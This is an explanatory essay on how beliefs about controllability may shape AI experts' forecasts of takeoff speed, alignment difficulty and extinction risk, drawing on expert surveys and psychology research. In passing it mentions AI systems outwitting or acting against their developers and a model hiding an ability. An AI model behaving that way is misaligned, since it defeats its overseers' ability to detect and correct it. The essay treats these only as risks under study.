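# How beliefs about controllability shape experts' AI risk forecasts and strategy

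## The question and the forecasts it concerns

Experts on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how fast it will advance, how hard it will be to make safe, and what to do about it. Part of that disagreement may come from differing control beliefs, meaning beliefs about how far a person, group or society can determine an outcome. Psychologists have measured such beliefs for decades. The question of whether they shape AI experts' forecasts or policy preferences is newer and largely untested.

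Two hypothetical researchers, Ines and Walter, have read the same papers. Ines expects AI to improve gradually. She thinks developers can get AI systems to do what people want, and that ordinary engineering (testing, fixing faults, writing standards) will be enough. Walter expects an abrupt jump in ability. He thinks nobody knows how to make the resulting systems do what people want, and that testing and fixing will fail because people may not get a chance to fix the first serious fault.

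A difference in one belief could explain both sets of answers. If Ines thinks people generally steer what they build, she will tend to assume that developers set the pace, that a misbehaving system has a design problem that can be fixed, and that somebody will fix it. If Walter thinks competition and complexity drive events regardless of what anyone intends, each of his answers follows about as easily. At least one survey of AI experts has found two clusters of respondents, those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent.

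The pattern alone proves little, though, because the three answers also support one another. If AI goes from human level to far beyond it within months, engineers have little time to find faults, so the safety problem gets harder and the method of testing and fixing becomes much less useful. Someone who changed their mind about speed on purely technical grounds would have good reason to revise the other two answers.

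### The forecasts and the interventions

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Someone can expect AI to reach human level soon and still expect a slow takeoff. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) asked experts about both the date and the speed, as did *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. The 2023 survey described a feedback loop in which AI systems do nearly all research and development and, in under five years, make technological progress more than ten times faster. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. Forecasts in the same survey leaned towards a slow takeoff but left a substantial chance of a fast one. The median estimate was a 10% chance that AI would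 be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of matching them, and a 60% chance within thirty years.

Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to make advanced AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. Grace and colleagues asked about it using a concern raised by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that an advanced system may follow a request literally but miss what the person wanted. About 57% of respondents called this problem harder or much harder than other problems in AI. Because the question compares alignment with other AI problems, a researcher who expects most of those problems to be solved within a decade could answer "harder" and still worry little about alignment.

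P(doom) is informal shorthand for a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. It depends on the other two forecasts. In the simplest version,

P(doom) = P(fast) × P(disaster if fast) + P(slow) × P(disaster if slow).

Suppose, as an invented example, that Ines gives fast takeoff a 10% chance, and disaster a 20% chance if takeoff is fast and 1% if it is slow. Her P(doom) is about 3%. Walter gives fast takeoff an 80% chance, and disaster a 70% chance if takeoff is fast and 20% if it is slow, so his P(doom) is 60%. If Walter adopted Ines's estimate for takeoff speed and kept his other estimates, his P(doom) would drop to 25%. Differences on separate questions can thus multiply into a very large difference in P(doom).

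Published figures are harder to compare than Ines's and Walter's, because people attach different conditions to them. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites two. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put human extinction at about 50% without naming a time horizon. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. Williams's number is a conditional forecast, the probability of an outcome if a stated condition holds. It doesn't indicate how likely he thinks regulation is.

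The proposed responses fall into four broad kinds:

- Technical research tries to make AI systems themselves safer. In the 2023 survey, 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority.
- Regulation puts legal conditions on developers, for instance by restricting the release of a system that a government considers dangerous.
- Slowing or pausing development buys time for the other measures. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out the demanding version, in which halting the race requires coordination among all relevant companies and governments.
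- Preparing society to cope takes the arrival of advanced AI more or less as given and strengthens institutions, skills and defences. An essay in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) objects that such resilience is worthless if nobody survives to be resilient.

Experts also disagree about how fast AI should progress. When asked in 2023 which pace would make them most optimistic for humanity, 35% of researchers chose a slower one, 27% the current one and 39% a faster one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that by November 2026 more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The questions were worded differently, so the two results do not measure a trend.

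### How far experts differ

The most cited risk figures are three years old. Grace and colleagues asked 1,321 of their respondents how likely it is that advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very large numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) reanalysed these answers and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

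The wording of the question also matters. Grace and colleagues also asked respondents to divide 100% among five possible long-run outcomes of human-level AI. Respondents gave "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" a mean of 9% and, again, a median of 5%. A different random group answered a version of the extinction question that named human inability to control advanced AI as the cause. In that group, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with 47% for the general wording. Loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more probable than extinction from AI in general. The four-point gap may be due to chance, but the word "control" may also have brought a particular story to mind.

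The newest large panel with detailed risk figures is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly polls AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters, who have excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the results of the May and June 2026 round. Panelists estimated the chance, by 2100, of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The median expert put it at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10% if progress is rapid, so that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

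The median expert's forecast is eight percentage points higher in a rapid world than in a slow one. That is a fivefold increase, but it is far too small to explain the gap between Ines's 3% and Walter's 60%. Experts who differ that much must also disagree about whether alignment works and whether people react in time once the systems exist. Some of the panel's forecasters, for example, expected smaller disasters to trigger protective measures before any catastrophe reached the 10% threshold.

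Forecasts depend at least as much on who is asked as on how the question is worded. In a 2022 tournament that Grace and colleagues summarise, the median superforecaster put AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* (February 2026) covers 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk. Their median for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with individual answers from 5% to 95%. People who think the risk is negligible seldom make a career of it or travel to such a summit, so the high median partly reflects who attended. Public figures' estimates of "doom" vary even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from under 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy), but warns that some people mean extinction by "doom" and others mean permanent disempowerment.

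When a team at University College London asked AI researchers, in an open question, what worried them most about AI, few named existential risk. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that about 3% did, while 4% named alignment and control and nearly 11% named malicious use, the most common answer. These results are consistent with the 2023 survey, since a researcher can put the probability of extinction at 5% and still worry more about fraud and propaganda. But they suggest that most researchers in the field produce a P(doom) only when asked for one, which is some reason not to assume that every answer rests on a worked-out theory of control.

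### What a correlation can and cannot show

Much of the evidence on control beliefs is reported as a correlation coefficient, r, which measures how closely two quantities go together in a group, on a scale from −1 to 1. To calculate it, a researcher converts each person's two scores into standard deviations above or below the average (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average), multiplies them together, and averages the products across the group. An r of 0 means that the two quantities have no straight-line relationship, and a negative r means that one tends to fall as the other rises.

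Suppose someone scored experts on how uncontrollable they think AI development is, and compared the scores with their P(doom). With r = 0.2, a plot of the results would look like a shapeless cloud with a barely visible tilt. Take any two of the experts, and the one who sees AI as less controllable gives the higher P(doom) in about 56 pairs out of 100, where a coin toss would give 50. With r = 0.5 the tilt is plain to see, and the figure is about 67 pairs out of 100. (Both figures assume bell-shaped scores, which real P(doom) answers are not, so they are rough.)

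Kauk puts the standard deviation of the 2023 answers at 23 percentage points. At r = 0.2, an expert one standard deviation above average on the uncontrollability score would have a predicted P(doom) 4.6 points above average. At r = 0.5, it would be 11.5 points above. The square of r is the share of the variation in P(doom) that the score statistically accounts for, which is 4% at r = 0.2 and 25% at r = 0.5. Even at r = 0.5, the answers of experts with identical control beliefs would have a standard deviation of about 20 points. Beliefs about control could therefore matter a good deal and leave most of the disagreement unexplained.

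In the survey of AI safety leaders, respondents who expected human-level AI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates. The correlation between expected date and estimated risk was r = −0.25, but with only 59 respondents, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.5 and zero.

In the 2023 survey, researchers who had thought a lot about the question gave a median extinction risk of 9%, and those who had thought little about it gave 5%. This correlation does not show why the estimates differ. Thinking about AI risk may raise the estimate, or, as Grace and colleagues point out about a similar result, people who are already concerned may think about it more.

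In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) polled 89 people before and after a Harvard event at which Soares argued that advanced AI could cause extinction. Beforehand, familiarity with the topic had no significant relationship with risk estimates. Afterwards, the rank correlation was −0.25, with less familiar people giving higher estimates. The talk had raised many newcomers' estimates and left those of most well-read attendees unchanged. Someone who saw only the second poll might wrongly conclude that learning about AI risk lowers people's estimates. The audience chose to come, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, but neither affects this point about interpreting correlations.

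### Three claims to keep apart

"Control beliefs shape AI forecasts" can mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

1. **Control beliefs go together with forecasts.** Experts who think AI is controllable give lower risk estimates, say, or expect slower takeoff. Testing this takes only a questionnaire that measures both in the same people. Even here the record is thin: no published study seems to have given AI experts a standard scale for locus of control (a person's general expectation that outcomes depend on their own actions, or else on chance and other people) and compared the scores with their forecasts.
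2. **Control beliefs cause forecasts.** If Walter came to believe that people can steer technology, and learned nothing else, his P(doom) would fall. The influence might run the other way. Walter may have studied alignment, found it hard, and concluded from this that AI is uncontrollable, in which case his control belief is a summary of his evidence. Or his training and his colleagues may have given him both views at once.
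3. **Control beliefs distort forecasts.** They push estimates away from what the evidence supports. This does not follow from causation, because a control belief can be correct. If societies really are good at taming dangerous technologies, Ines's faith in them makes her forecast better.

Distortion is the hardest of the three to establish because it requires an independent standard for the right forecast, and nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100. The nearest substitute is accuracy on short-range questions, which *Assessing near-term accuracy* measures for 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had been settled by mid-2025. Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate, and both groups underestimated AI progress. Their median forecasts for AI-caused extinction had differed by a factor of eight, and short-range accuracy is no reason to prefer either.

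## What a belief about control can be about

Ines thinks people control what they build, and Walter thinks competition and complexity drive events. To test whether such views shape forecasts, both would have to specify who has control and over what. Ines might mean that she can run her own life, that engineers can fix their systems, or that governments can restrain companies. She could believe any one of these without the others.

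Control beliefs can be general, about life or the world at large, or AI-specific, about AI systems or the development of AI. Psychologists have mostly measured general control beliefs, and a person's general beliefs may not carry over to AI.

### Locus of control

The American psychologist Julian Rotter published the best-known scale for locus of control in 1966. Under a 1975 definition (in Bay Path University's *Rotter and Mischel*), people with an internal locus believe that what happens to them results from their own behaviour and attributes, while people with an external locus attribute it to luck, fate, chance or powerful others. Rotter's 1966 definition (in *Differenzierung des Konstruktes*, 1979) also counts as external the belief that events are unpredictable because of "the great complexity of the forces" around a person.

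Rotter regarded locus of control as a generalised expectancy, which a person forms over many situations and carries into new ones. He thought it mattered most in unfamiliar situations, where people have little direct experience to go on. Forecasting the behaviour of machines more capable than any human is a very unfamiliar task, so if locus of control shapes any forecasts, it plausibly shapes these.

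In the questionnaire, which UC San Diego publishes in full, respondents read 29 pairs of statements and pick the one in each pair that they believe more strongly. Six pairs are filler to disguise the purpose of the test. The score is the number of external choices among the other 23, so a high score means an external locus. In one pair, the internal choice is "What happens to me is my own doing", and the external choice is that one sometimes lacks control over the direction of one's life.

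Other pairs have little to do with the respondent's own life. Five of the 23 scored pairs concern politics or war. In one of these, people choose between the view that in world affairs most of us are "victims of forces we can neither understand, nor control" and the view that people can control world events through political activity. Suppose one researcher gives external answers to these five pairs and internal answers to the rest, while another gives external answers to five pairs about luck in exams, jobs and friendships and internal answers to the rest. Both score 5, although they hold opposite views on whether society can control its own affairs.

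In 1969, psychologists reported a factor analysis (a method of finding which answers tend to go together) of Black American students' responses to questions of this kind. The first-person items grouped separately from those about what brings success to people in general. A student who expects discrimination can believe that hard work generally brings success but doubt that his own will.

In 1973 Hanna Levenson, another American psychologist, divided external control into powerful others and chance. *28 Measures of Locus of Control* (Halpert and Hill, 2011) reprints her 24 items, which give separate scores for these two and for internal control. All the items concern the respondent's own life, and Levenson matched their topics across the three scores. For example, one item says that car accidents depend mostly on "how good of a driver I am" (internal). Another says they are "mostly a matter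 of luck" (chance), and a third says they depend on "the other driver", who counts here as a powerful other. Respondents rate each statement separately, so someone can believe in both skill and luck.

The split can reveal relationships that a single score hides. Halpert and Hill mention a 1977 study in which Culver and Morgan found that reading achievement was negatively related to Levenson's chance score but not significantly related to scores on Rotter's scale. Levenson found that anti-pollution activism differed between people who scored high on powerful others and people who scored high on chance.

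But Levenson's division does not cover some beliefs about AI. Walter does not attribute the race between AI companies to luck, and he does not think any powerful person directs it. The head of every company may feel as trapped as he does. Walter's view is closest to the complexity in Rotter's 1966 definition, which Levenson's scale does not score separately.

Using these scales to survey AI experts would raise further problems. Borich and Paver tested several of them in 1974, including Rotter's and Levenson's, and could not confirm that they measure what they are supposed to measure. A survey that used them might therefore miss a real link between locus of control and P(doom). Scores also vary between countries. In a 1981 comparison cited by Halpert and Hill, American students scored lower on chance than German and Japanese students, so in a survey of researchers from many countries, a national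 difference could look like an effect of control beliefs. Specialised scales might work better. Psychologists have written them for drinking, headaches, traffic and prison, but Halpert and Hill's collection has none for technology.

Even surveys with little time can measure beliefs about control. *The IE-4* (Kovaleva, 2012) presented a short scale for such surveys because the established German scales had twenty to thirty items or more.

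### Self-efficacy and collective efficacy

The psychologist Albert Bandura developed the concept of self-efficacy, the belief that one can carry out the action a goal requires. Someone can have this belief and still doubt that the action will achieve anything. A questionnaire item for an AI researcher might read, "I could design a test that reveals whether a model is hiding an ability." (This item and the other AI items below are illustrations, not taken from a standard scale.) Self-efficacy is specific to a task, so the same researcher may have little confidence in her ability to persuade a minister.

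Bandura (1982), in *Self-Efficacy Mechanism in Human Agency*, distinguished two reasons for giving up. People may doubt that they can do what is required, or they may trust their ability but expect their surroundings not to respond. Training helps people who doubt their ability, but those in an unresponsive environment need the environment to change instead.

Bandura argued that the two beliefs together predict behaviour better than either alone. Confident people act with assurance when their environment is responsive. When it is not, they try harder, protest or try to change it. People who lack confidence tend to become apathetic if they see nobody else succeeding, but are more likely to blame themselves and despair if they see others like themselves succeed.

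Collective efficacy is the corresponding belief about a group. A survey item might read, "If the leading AI developers tried to agree on a common safety standard, they would succeed." Bandura thought that a group of habitual self-doubters would seldom have much collective efficacy, but he also saw that confident factions can paralyse a society by blocking one another. People then have more influence as members of factions but achieve less together. For example, the staff of an AI company, a campaign group and a ministry might all be confident that their own organisation can get things done, while their country fails to pass any law on AI.

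Bandura described a middle position, proxy control, in which people with little direct power try to influence those who have it, and then depend on the competence and goodwill of the powerful. Most people could control AI only by proxy. The same is true of many AI researchers, who do not decide what the leading companies build.

In 1982 Bandura listed complex technologies among the things that undermine collective efficacy, because most people neither understand them nor believe they can influence them. He thought most people grudgingly left control to technical specialists and officials. He was more hopeful in *Reflections on an Agentic Theory of Human Behavior* (2007), where he wrote that accelerating technological change was giving people more opportunities to influence the events that affect their lives. Both statements can be true, because a technology can give individuals new powers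 even if they cannot control how it develops.

### Steering a technology

A survey item on whether society can steer AI might read, "Governments could stop the development of a dangerous kind of AI if most people wanted them to." The nearest standard items are in a scale David Reid and Edward Ware published in 1974. Halpert and Hill list the scale's twelve items on control over the social system. In one, respondents can choose the statement "With enough effort people can wipe out political corruption".

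People who doubt that society can steer technology often hold some form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by a logic of its own and that society has to adapt. The view combines a claim about arrival, that inventions come in a more or less fixed order whatever anyone wants, with a claim about effects, that inventions then determine how people live and work. The economist Robert Heilbroner defended a moderate determinism in the essay *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), partly on the ground that different people often make the same discovery independently at about the same time, which suggests that if one inventor had not made it, another would have.

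Opponents reply that societies have done very different things with the same knowledge. France gets most of its electricity from nuclear power, while Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. This is good evidence against the claim about effects but little evidence against the claim about arrival, since both countries had learned to build reactors. An AI researcher could likewise think that somebody will build very capable AI whatever governments do, but that laws will still determine who may use it and for what.

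The British scholar David Collingridge described a different obstacle in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and change has become slow and expensive. Collingridge mentioned an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. Few people owned cars then, so the commission could have recommended almost any rule, but it had no way of foreseeing congestion or suburbs. Once those effects were visible, its successors had to deal with millions of drivers.

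If Collingridge was right, the answer to "Can society steer AI?" depends on when society tries. Someone who answers yes, meaning that governments could act now, may agree with someone who answers no, meaning that governments will not know what to do until it is too late. Collingridge advised people to choose technologies that they could still correct after discovering their mistakes. This advice assumes that people have a choice, so he was not a determinist.

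### Controlling AI systems

Controlling the AI systems themselves is more a matter of engineering than of politics. Developers might keep control by aligning a system, or by restraining one that pursues something they did not intend. A survey item about restraint might read: "If an advanced AI system acted against its developers' wishes, they could stop it before it did serious harm." A researcher who doubts that developers will solve alignment may still agree, perhaps because she trusts monitoring and off switches.

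Survey questions often don't specify the kind of control. When Grace and colleagues asked about extinction caused by human inability to control advanced AI, one respondent may have pictured a system that outwits its developers, and another may have pictured governments that fail to stop a reckless company from building advanced AI.

### Polak's two questions

Someone can believe that people have a great deal of control and still expect them to use it badly. The Dutch sociologist Fred Polak therefore separated the question of whether we expect the future to be better or worse than the present from the question of whether we feel that we can influence it. The *Polak Game*, a workshop guide from the Finnish public fund Sitra, presents both questions from his book *The Image of the Future*. Someone can hold either of two kinds of optimism without the other. Essence optimism is the belief that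 the world is heading somewhere good, and influence optimism is the belief that people can change the future.

Suppose a forecaster estimates the chance of a good outcome if people make a serious effort and the chance if they do not. The forecaster is an essence optimist if both estimates are high, and an influence optimist if the first is much higher than the second. Someone who answers 30% with effort and 10% without is an essence pessimist, because a bad outcome is more likely in either case, but an influence optimist, because effort triples the chance of a good one. Someone who answers 90% in both cases is an essence optimist and an influence pessimist.

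The futurists Peter Hayward and Stuart Candy developed a group exercise from Polak's questions. In *Where do you stand?*, Candy (2017) recalls that Hayward ran it in Honolulu more than a dozen years earlier. In Sitra's version, the facilitator draws two crossing axes in the room and asks participants to think 20 years ahead. They first move along one axis according to whether they think things will have got better or worse. They then move along the other according to how far they feel they can influence developments in that time, which puts each person in one of four quadrants. The facilitator asks people why they are standing there, invites questions between the groups, and may ask why nobody chose an empty quadrant.

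Researchers in Serbia and Croatia played the game with 104 university students, mostly women and all training in teaching or psychology. The topic was the future of education. The table gives Hayward and Candy's names for the quadrants and the number of students who finished in each.

| Quadrant | Direction | Influence | Serbia (58 students) | Croatia (46 students) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful | Getting better | We can make things better still | 21 | 31 |
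| Service-oriented | Getting better | We play our part among larger forces | 2 | 0 |
| Realistic, or stoic | Getting worse | I can make a difference here and now | 29 | 15 |
| Free, or "que sera, sera" | Getting worse | There is nothing I can do | 6 | 0 |

Of the students, 96 (92.3%) were influence optimists, although 50 (48%) thought education was getting worse. The two answers were only weakly correlated (about r = 0.16). Influence optimists made up 96% of the students who expected improvement and 88% of those who expected decline. The correlation is a rough estimate because only eight students were influence pessimists.

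The 92.3% figure probably overstates how far the students thought they could change the future. Of the 96 influence optimists, 44 stood in the stoic quadrant, which Hayward and Candy describe as a place for people whose actions may not change the future but are worthwhile anyway. A student who expects to help one class of children and change nothing else would fit that description. The students also chose their places in front of their classmates. They were preparing for professions that would give them some direct influence on education, whereas few people have such influence on the development of AI.

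It is also unclear whose influence they had in mind. One student pointed out that citizens had voted for the politicians they complained about, a remark about collective control. Another said that people have to start with themselves. In Sitra's version, participants think about their own actions, whereas Polak's influence optimism concerns people in general. An AI researcher who thinks that governments could stop the race between companies, but that she has no say in it, would not know where to stand in the exercise.

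Social position can also affect where people stand in the game. Hayward, quoted by Candy, observes that the game often makes it obvious who in a group feels powerful and who does not. The head of a leading AI company and a doctoral student might agree on every technical question and still end up in different quadrants, and both could be right about their own influence.

The Futures Consciousness Scale, which Fanny Lalot, Sanna Ahvenharju and colleagues published in 2020, is a more conventional questionnaire. It has five parts: time perspective, agency beliefs, openness to alternatives, systems perception and concern for others. Agency beliefs are a person's trust in their own ability to influence future events, so they overlap with internal locus of control and self-efficacy. Its developers validated the scale by using factor analysis to check that the answers fell into the five intended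 groups, and by comparing scores with those on related scales and with future-oriented behaviour. These checks support the scale as a measure of a person's general outlook, but they did not test beliefs about technology. An AI expert could score high on agency beliefs while holding almost any view on whether AI is controllable.

### Three researchers who are hard to classify

Maren runs experiments on AI systems and trusts herself to get them right. She also thinks nobody could control a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything. These views are consistent because one is about her own work and the other is about a future machine. She might score as strongly internal on Rotter's scale and still give a P(doom) of 60%.

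Bandura distinguished control over outcomes from control over the social systems that determine them, and he expected confident people who get no results to try to change the system. On this theory, Maren might leave the laboratory and campaign for a ban on superintelligence. But the campaign makes sense only if she thinks society might be able to steer the development of AI, so she would combine pessimism about AI systems with some optimism about governments.

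Tobias has almost the reverse view. He thinks engineers can make AI systems do what their owners want, but that nobody can control the race between companies, because each would like to slow down but none will do so alone. If someone asked him whether AI is controllable, he could honestly answer either yes or no. Researchers who sorted experts by whether they see AI as a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent would put Tobias in the first group and miss his concern about the race. Obedient systems might add to his worries, since they would also obey a dictator.

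Odile expects a good outcome whatever anyone does, perhaps because she thinks more intelligent systems will also be kinder. She belongs in the service-oriented quadrant, which included only two of the 104 students. Her P(doom) could be as low as Ines's 3%, although she has no faith in human control. Heinäjärvi (2018), in *Accentuate the Positive*, reports a related distinction from earlier research, in which optimists expect good outcomes from external sources and hopeful people take responsibility for bringing them about. Ines is hopeful in this sense, while Odile is only optimistic.

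If developers stopped testing their systems and governments gave up on regulation, Ines would have to raise her P(doom) because her low figure depends on people finding and fixing faults, but Odile would have no reason to change hers.

### Which beliefs should respond to evidence about AI

If engineers found a reliable way to stop any misbehaving AI system, people who had thought this impossible ought to change their minds about AI systems, but not about whether their exam results depended on effort. Walter's belief that AI is uncontrollable may just summarise his evidence about AI, whereas his locus of control could hardly do so. A correlation between locus of control and P(doom) would therefore be harder to explain by people's evidence about AI.

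| Belief | Whose control | Over what | Should evidence about AI change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal locus of control | One's own | What happens in one's life | Hardly |
| Belief in powerful others | Other people's | What happens in one's life | Only if AI gives others more power over it |
| Belief in chance | Nobody's | What happens in one's life | Hardly |
| Self-efficacy | One's own | Carrying out a particular task | Yes, if the task involves AI |
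| Collective efficacy | A group's | Carrying out a joint action | Yes, if the evidence concerns how that group has dealt with AI |
| Agency beliefs (Futures Consciousness Scale) | One's own | Future events | A little, if AI changes what individuals can do |
| Society can steer technology | Governments, companies and the public | Which technologies people develop, and how they use them | Yes for AI; only a little for technology in general |
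| AI systems are controllable | Developers and users | What the systems do | Yes, directly |
| Influence optimism | People in general (in the Polak Game, often one's own) | The future | Yes, as far as the future depends on AI |
| Essence optimism | Nobody's in particular | The direction of the world, with or without human control | Yes, as far as that direction depends on AI |

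## What psychology has found about control beliefs and risk judgments

Psychologists have studied how control beliefs relate to risk judgments since the 1970s, mostly by asking people about ordinary misfortunes such as illness and accidents. Their best-known result is that people think they are safer than average, especially from dangers they feel they can control. Ines, who thinks people control what they build and has a P(doom) of 3%, might have the same tendency when judging AI risk. Whether the comparison is fair depends on what the experiments measured.

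### Feeling safer than average

In a 1980 study by the psychologist Neil Weinstein, 258 students compared their own chances of experiencing 42 events, from owning a home to developing a drinking problem, with those of their classmates. On average, they thought good events were more likely to happen to them and bad events less likely. Any one student may be safer than average, but the group as a whole cannot be safer than its own average, so Weinstein concluded that the group was too optimistic.

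Other students rated how controllable each event was, and optimism about misfortunes was greatest for the ones they considered controllable. A 2002 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier studies) by Cynthia Klein and Marie Helweg-Larsen also found that greater perceived control went with greater optimism. *Warmth and competence predict overoptimistic beliefs for out-group but not in-group members* (Dricu, Bührer and colleagues, 2018) reports that later research mostly supports this link. People give similar estimates for themselves and others when an event seems uncontrollable, and more favourable estimates for themselves when it seems controllable.

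These results compare events, whereas the disagreement about AI is between people. Hoorens, Scambler and colleagues (2022), in *Comparative Optimism, Self-Superiority, Egocentric Impact Perception and Health Information Seeking*, cite earlier findings of a similar pattern among people: those who perceive more control are also more inclined to think their own future will be better than other people's.

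One possible reason is that people notice their own precautions and forget that others take them too. Weinstein tested this by asking students to list the factors that affected their own chances of experiencing eight events, then showing the lists to a second group. The second group's optimism about the same events shrank but did not disappear.

### The statistical objection

Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017) argue in *Unrealistic comparative optimism* that unbiased people could also have produced Weinstein's results. When an event is controllable, people know something about how they differ from the average. The average risk of lung cancer, for example, covers both smokers and non-smokers, so a non-smoker who rates her own risk as below average is probably right.

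Harris and colleagues put the average risk of lung cancer in the UK at about 6%. Suppose (these figures are invented) that 20% of people smoke and have a 22% risk, and that the other 80% have a 2% risk. The average is then 0.2 × 22% + 0.8 × 2% = 6%. Studies like Weinstein's usually have people answer on a scale from −3 (much less likely than the average person) to +3 (much more likely). If every non-smoker circles −1 and every smoker circles +3, the group's mean answer is

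0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 3 = −0.2.

A researcher would normally interpret this negative number as optimism, even though nobody has made a mistake. The answers would balance only if smokers circled +4, which is not on the scale.

If a disease also affects 6% of people but strikes at random, nobody has any reason to think their own risk differs from the average. Everyone should then circle 0, and the mean is 0. The group looks optimistic about the controllable disease and realistic about the uncontrollable one, which is the pattern psychologists had found, even though nobody in this example is thinking wishfully.

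The distortion gets worse when people know more and the event is rare. In a thought experiment by Harris and colleagues, people know for certain whether they will get lung cancer. The 6% who will get it circle +3 and the rest circle −1, so the mean is −0.76. Small samples add to the distortion because they tend to include too few of the people who will get the disease. If a sample of 100 includes only five of them, the mean falls to −0.80.

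Rare good events offer a way to tell wishful thinking from a statistical artefact. Wishful thinkers should overestimate their chance of experiencing such an event. The artefact should instead look like pessimism, because most people will never experience the event and, if they have some idea of this, will correctly rate their chances as below average. Harris and colleagues ran five studies that controlled for the statistical problems and found no remaining optimism. In two of them, participants overestimated the probability of severe outcomes compared with neutral ones, the opposite of what wishful thinking would produce.

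The objection means that the usual method cannot show that people are too optimistic about what they control, though they may be. It also suggests that knowledge may explain effects that psychologists had attributed to control. For example, a family history of a disease gives people information about their own risk but no control over it. Similarly, an AI developer who thinks her company's systems are safer than average may simply know how thoroughly her colleagues test them.

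### The illusion of control

Lotteries largely avoid this objection, because choosing a ticket gives the buyer no information about whether it will win. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Ellen Langer sold one-dollar lottery tickets to office workers. She let some of them choose a ticket and handed one to the others. Before the draw, she asked how much they would sell their tickets for. Those who had chosen their tickets named an average price of $8.67, compared with $1.96 for the others.

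Langer called this an illusion of control, an expectation of success higher than the objective odds justify. She thought it arises when a game of chance resembles a game of skill, for instance because players make choices, are familiar with the materials or compete with somebody. In another of her experiments, people played a card-drawing game of pure luck against an opponent. They bet more when the opponent seemed nervous than when he seemed confident.

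The price someone asks for a ticket is an imperfect measure of how likely she thinks it is to win. If she chose the ticket herself, she might ask for more because she would regret selling a winner. People also don't always overestimate their control. Francesca Gino, Zachariah Sharek and Don Moore reported in 2011 that people with little control over an outcome overestimated how much they had, while people with a lot of control underestimated it.

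AI developers choose how to build their systems, know them well and compete with other companies, so their work has most of the cues that Langer thought produce the illusion of control. These cues might make developers too confident if advanced AI is hard to control, but the later experiments suggest that developers might not be confident enough if it is easy to control. To predict which mistake they make, a psychologist would first have to know how controllable advanced AI is, which Ines and Walter disagree about.

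### Dread

Control also affects which hazards frighten people. From the late 1970s, Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked Americans to rate how new, voluntary and controllable various hazards were, among other qualities. The ratings tended to vary together, and a factor analysis reduced most of the variation to two dimensions. Slovic called one dread. Hazards that score high on it seem uncontrollable, deadly and capable of killing many people at once. Nuclear weapons score high and power lawnmowers low. The other dimension covers hazards that are new, hard to observe or slow to show their effects.

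The more the public dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was and the more they wanted government to regulate it. An AI catastrophe would plausibly score high on both dimensions. But these ratings cannot show that a lack of control by itself causes dread, because most of the hazards people considered uncontrollable could also kill a great many people.

A pattern that appears when comparing hazards may also be absent when comparing people. Even if everyone agreed that nuclear war is less controllable and more dreadful than skiing, it would not follow that people who feel in control of their lives dread nuclear war less than others do.

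In a 1979 comparison of 30 activities and technologies, students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while a panel of experts on risk ranked it twentieth. The experts' ratings closely followed the number of deaths each hazard caused per year and had little relation to dread. This pattern may not apply to AI experts, because nobody has death statistics for an AI takeover. Without them, experts may have to rely more on qualities such as controllability, as the public did. No study of dread seems to have tested this for AI experts.

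Risk ratings may also reflect how much people like or dislike a technology overall. Slovic and Ali Alhakami found in 1994 that people who consider a technology risky tend to think it has few benefits, even though risky technologies often survive because they are useful. If people call AI both dangerous and uncontrollable because they dislike it, the two answers will be correlated even if neither influenced the other.

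### From personal risks to a shared catastrophe

Weinstein began a line of studies that compare a person's own risk with other people's. That comparison doesn't work for P(doom), because if AI kills everyone, no one can be safer than average.

Even in a pandemic, which threatens whole populations, each person can wash their hands, stay at home and hope to escape. Hoorens and colleagues surveyed 8,696 Dutch-speaking adults, nearly all in Belgium, during the first COVID-19 lockdown in 2020. On average, respondents thought they were less likely than others of their age and gender to catch the disease, pass it on or become severely ill. Those who felt safer than average from infection also used fewer sources of information about the disease. Researchers who feel that AI is under control may likewise read less about how it might go wrong, but the survey finding is only a correlation and concerns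 a different hazard.

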